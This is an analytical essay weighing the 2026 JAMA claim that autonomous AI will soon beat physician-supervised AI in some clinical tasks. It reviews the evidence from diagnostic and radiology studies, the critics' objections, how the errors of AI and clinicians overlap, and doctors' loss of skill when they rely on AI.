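*Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an essay published in JAMA in August 2026, argues that medicine is close to the point where physicians' supervision of AI does harm. The bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and his coauthors, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla, name five tasks on which language models already match or beat physicians: taking a history, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing according to guidelines and managing chronic disease. They expect AI alone to do better at these tasks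 than physicians who use or supervise it, and they predict that autonomous systems will be ready for some clinical work by 2030.

Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) and epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) summarise the main results. Much of their evidence compares AI with physicians who had no help from it.

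| Measure | AI | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis ranked first in complex cases (OpenAI's o3) | 60% of 377 cases | 15.9% of a 302-case subset |
| Appropriate treatment in simulated consultations (Google's AMIE) | 90% | 37% |
| Favourable ratings for drawing out the patient's complaint (AMIE) | 97% | 50% |
| Median time to reach the best insulin dose in type 2 diabetes (a voice assistant) | 15 days | More than 56 days |

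The insulin trial is the most persuasive of these because it involved real patients. But the assistant may have been faster partly because it could adjust doses more often than a clinic can offer appointments.

These comparisons don't show that a physician makes the AI worse, because none of them includes a physician working with it. The essay's evidence for that claim comes from a smaller set of studies. A 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine, found that pairing people with AI improved results when the people were better than the AI and worsened them when the AI was better. In a study of diagnostic reasoning, physicians using GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 92% for GPT-4 alone.

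A physician who can consult a model may ask it the wrong question or ignore it. Reviewing the model's finished answer and changing part of it is a different task, so the 16-point gap does not measure how much checking worsens decisions. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), an article in BMJ Digital Health & AI, adds that many participants in studies of this kind had never used an advanced language model.

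A later result suggests a much smaller loss. TechTarget's *AI outperforms docs on clinical reasoning, but not ready for solo work* describes a comparison on five written cases about how to manage a patient. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 41 percentage points higher than GPT-4 alone and 41.9 points higher than physicians using GPT-4. The physicians therefore scored only about one point below the model they were using. (The 41.9 points don't show that physicians spoil AI advice, because the physicians had an older model than the one they were up against.)

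Emanuel expects the problem to grow as AI improves. In *Ezekiel Emanuel*, an interview with Southwick (2026), he says that if AI is right 99.9% of the time, a doctor's correction is more likely to introduce an error than to remove one. If doctors rejected one correct answer in twenty and corrected 40% of errors, as in the example, checking would reduce such a tool's accuracy to about 95%. But doctors would be unlikely to keep rejecting that many correct answers from a tool that almost never errs. If they still corrected 40% of its errors, checking would improve accuracy as long as they wrongly overrode fewer than about one correct answer in 2,500. They might meet that demanding standard if they overrode the tool only for a definite reason, such as an allergy in the patient's chart.

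Two of the four authors, Vinod Khosla and his son Neal, have money at stake. Vinod was an early investor in OpenAI and has also invested in Curai Health, an online primary care company that Neal runs. In a follow-up article, *Medicine Needs to Get Serious About AI*, Vinod discloses an investment in a primary care start-up co-founded by his son, where doctors supervise AI assistants. The family therefore has a financial interest in supervised care too, but a company that could do without the doctors would presumably have lower costs.

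These interests are a reason to look closely at which studies the essay counts. According to epocrates, the essay dismisses a meta-analysis that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of its 83 studies used older versions of ChatGPT. Yet the 92% score also comes from an old model. One could fairly reply that if even GPT-4 beat physicians, newer models should beat them more easily. That reply supports the claim about AI alone better than the claim about supervision, because physicians may also have become better at using these models since then.

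### What the critics say

The American Medical Association disagrees with the essay. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* that "physicians have to be in the loop" and that performing a diagnostic test is not the same as practising medicine. He may be right, but neither point rebuts the essay's claim about accuracy. A physician who is indispensable for explaining a prognosis can still make a drug dose worse by changing it.

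Whyte's objections to the evidence are stronger. TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina* reports his complaint that many of the studies are unblinded simulations and that not all of them support the thesis. In an earlier report with the AMA, the Digital Medicine Society (DiMe) noted that AI's results don't consistently hold in real clinical settings and that about 60% of AI pilots never lead to sustained use.

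In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*, Ranji draws on decades of work on improving the quality of care to explain why the gap between simulations and patients matters. He distinguishes the process of care, such as whether a doctor follows a guideline, from its outcomes, such as whether the patient recovers. Hospitals have often improved a process without improving the outcome. He cites a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics, where a language-model tool improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not affect treatment failure, the trial's main outcome.

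The Kenyan trial tested clinicians who used AI, so it provides no direct evidence about AI working alone. Emanuel could even argue that the clinicians wasted good advice. But the trial does undermine the inference that better-rated decisions make patients healthier, and nearly all the essay's evidence depends on that inference. Evidence for human checking calls for the same caution, because most of it also measures errors rather than patient outcomes.

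Emanuel and Baker-Butler have some evidence from real visits. The physician and author Robert Wachter accepts that doctors "may sometimes get in the way" when an AI has a curated set of facts, but he doubts that AI can gather those facts from patients. He points to an Oxford study in which AI diagnosed cases much less accurately when laypeople described them than when it received a written clinical summary. In a reply that Wachter published on his own site in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026), Emanuel and Baker-Butler object that the laypeople were describing someone else's symptoms. One of them described the worst headache of a patient's life as a "bad headache".

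A study by Zeltzer covered 461 real visits in which an AI questioned patients online and suggested treatment. The physicians who saw these patients had access to the suggestions, but their own recommendations were worse than the AI's. Real visits are closer to clinical practice than any written case, but the study compared recommendations rather than patient outcomes. It also can't show whether the physicians read good advice and rejected it or never looked at it, and a hospital would need to fix these two problems differently.

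### Does a pair beat its better member?

A clinician with AI can do better than a clinician alone and still do worse than the AI. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 52 clinical studies and found that AI can improve clinicians' performance, but that the pair rarely achieves full complementarity, in which each makes up for the other's weaknesses. Junior clinicians gained more than senior ones. The JAMA essay cites this review because the pairs did not outperform AI alone. That finding doesn't show that the pairs did worse than AI alone, so the review supports only part of the essay's claim.

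Liu and colleagues also found that clinicians gained more when they saw the case and the AI's output together than when they judged the case themselves first. That fits the trial by Everett and colleagues, who planted no errors in the AI's advice.

The most detailed explanation of why human-AI pairs perform worse than expected comes from radiology. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which professional radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without contextual information that the AI did not have. On average, the contextual information improved their performance, but the AI's predictions did not. The August 2026 version reports the same result.

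Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight, and they treated it as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same image. The second mistake can make a radiologist overconfident. Suppose her own reading puts the odds of pneumonia at 3 to 1, a probability of 75%, and the AI then flags pneumonia, which it does four times as often for patients who have it as for patients who don't. If the flag were independent of her reading, she could multiply 3 by 4 to get odds of 12 to 1, a probability of 92%. But if the AI is reacting to the same ambiguous shadow she saw, its flag adds almost no information, and the probability stays near 75%.

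A radiologist can ignore the AI when it could correct her and become too confident when it agrees with her. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless these habits can be corrected, most cases should go to either a radiologist or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist with AI assistance. This complicates the JAMA essay, which treats radiology as the one exception where humans and AI work best together.

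*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), a later experiment on fact-checking, reached a similar conclusion. People made less effort when the AI was confident. They also responded too little to its predictions, mainly because they overrated their own judgement. The best policy automated the confident cases and sent the uncertain ones to people with the AI's prediction, though showing the prediction added negligible benefit. Such a policy is safe in a hospital only if the tool's confidence is accurate for the hospital's own patients.

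Evidence from ordinary practice is harder to interpret. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) examined scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. When the radiologist had diagnosed a clot that the AI did not detect, the radiologist and the AI agreed on 54% of follow-up scans that there was no clot. The radiologist may have been wrong to override the AI in some of these cases. But treatment can also clear a clot, so a clear follow-up scan doesn't prove that the original diagnosis was wrong.

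### Whether their errors overlap

A clinician can improve on a more accurate AI only if she correctly decides some of the cases the AI gets wrong. Suppose, in a hypothetical set of 2,000 yes-or-no cases, the AI is right on 95%, a clinician working alone is right on 85%, and their errors are unrelated. The AI makes 100 errors and she makes 300, and both are wrong on about 15 cases. They disagree on about 370 cases, of which the AI is right on 285 and she is right on 85.

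Accuracy falls to 85% if the clinician always insists on her own answer, and stays at 95% if she always defers to the AI, in which case her work adds nothing. But the disagreements are still useful, because 85 of the AI's 100 errors are among the 370 disputed cases. A second clinician or a laboratory test could settle these cases. If that third opinion were right in 90% of them, overall accuracy would reach 97.4%. It would have to be right in more than 77% of them to improve on the AI alone, and disputed cases may well be harder than average.

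This gain disappears if the clinician's errors include all 100 of the AI's errors, because the AI is then right whenever the two disagree. For example, if both would miscalculate a dose because they rely on the same out-of-date weight, no disagreement reveals the error. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model centered on this overlap. In the model, when people wrongly treat the AI's advice as independent of what they know, the overlap and the AI's capability together determine whether pairing helps or impairs decisions.

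Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu use the same two considerations, relative accuracy and the complementarity of errors, to sort clinical tasks into four zones with different workflows. The zones are human-dominant, AI-dominant, hybrid review and disagreement resolution. The arithmetic above suggests how the hospital assistant's tasks might fit them:

- *Human-dominant.* Nobody has tested the assistant on insulin doses for children, and the ward's specialists are good at them. The specialist should decide, and should need a strong reason to change her answer because the assistant disagrees.
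- *AI-dominant.* The assistant turns out to be much better than staff at some routine calculation, and staff miss nearly all the errors it makes. The hospital should use its output, limit overrides to a few stated reasons, and audit a sample.
- *Hybrid review.* The assistant calculates well but sometimes overlooks insulin that is still active in the body. The clinician should check the medication chart for earlier doses and leave the rest of the calculation alone.
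- *Disagreement resolution.* The assistant and the clinician are both good at a task and make different mistakes. Each should answer separately, and a third source should settle the cases where they differ.

Asking this about each task is more useful than asking whether to keep a human in the loop in general, because the answer can differ between tasks on the same screen. The overlap is hard to measure because it depends on what clinicians would have decided without the AI, and nobody records that once they use the AI every day. The silent test before deployment is a good time to record it, because staff are still deciding for themselves. An update or a new group of patients may move a task to another zone. In some places, the law requires human review whatever the zone.

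Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu also object to calling the effect in the trial by Qazi and colleagues automation bias. Physicians in that trial scored 14 points lower with flawed advice. There is a good case for the objection, because a physician who knows that an adviser is usually better than she is will do best to follow it in most cases, even though she will then be wrong when it is wrong. Planting errors in the advice therefore lowers her score even if she gave it a sensible amount of scrutiny. Moray and Inagaki similarly argue that a missed error does not prove complacency.

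To show bias, researchers would have to show that physicians accepted answers they had good reason to doubt, such as answers that contradicted a fact in the written case. A hospital should help staff check the tool's answers if they scrutinise them too little. But if staff are sensibly following a tool that is better than they are, more checking could lower accuracy, and the hospital should look for the tool's errors in other ways.

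### When checkers lose their skill

A person may also become a less useful checker as they use the tool. If lack of practice cut the share of errors that the checker in the first example corrects from 40% to 20%, the break-even point would fall from about 89% to 80%. Her checks would then no longer improve even the weaker tool's results.

The best-known evidence of this kind comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI software can mark possible adenomas, growths that may turn into cancer. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues reported on colonoscopies that experienced doctors did without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced such software. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these examinations before the introduction and 22.4% afterwards. One explanation is that they had come to depend on the marks and searched less carefully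 without them.

The study was observational and compared different patients before and after the software arrived, so other changes could explain the drop. Venet Osmani, a researcher in clinical AI, pointed out that the total number of colonoscopies nearly doubled after the software arrived, so the doctors may have been more tired or hurried. The study covered only a few months, which is too short to tell a lasting loss of skill from a temporary change in habits. It measured only how well doctors work without AI. Doctors who find fewer adenomas alone will probably also notice fewer that the software misses, but the study did not test this.

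The JAMA essay gives physicians' loss of skill as a reason to expect AI alone to pull ahead. But taking physicians out of a task would give them less practice at it. Emanuel concedes to Southwick that hospitals will need doctors who can work without AI during a power cut or a cyberattack. They will also need people who can audit the tool. A hospital that stops checking the tool's work on a task could therefore have staff do a small share of the cases unaided, then compare their answers with the tool's. This would give staff practice, show the hospital whether they could still take over, and keep the measurement of overlapping errors up to date.
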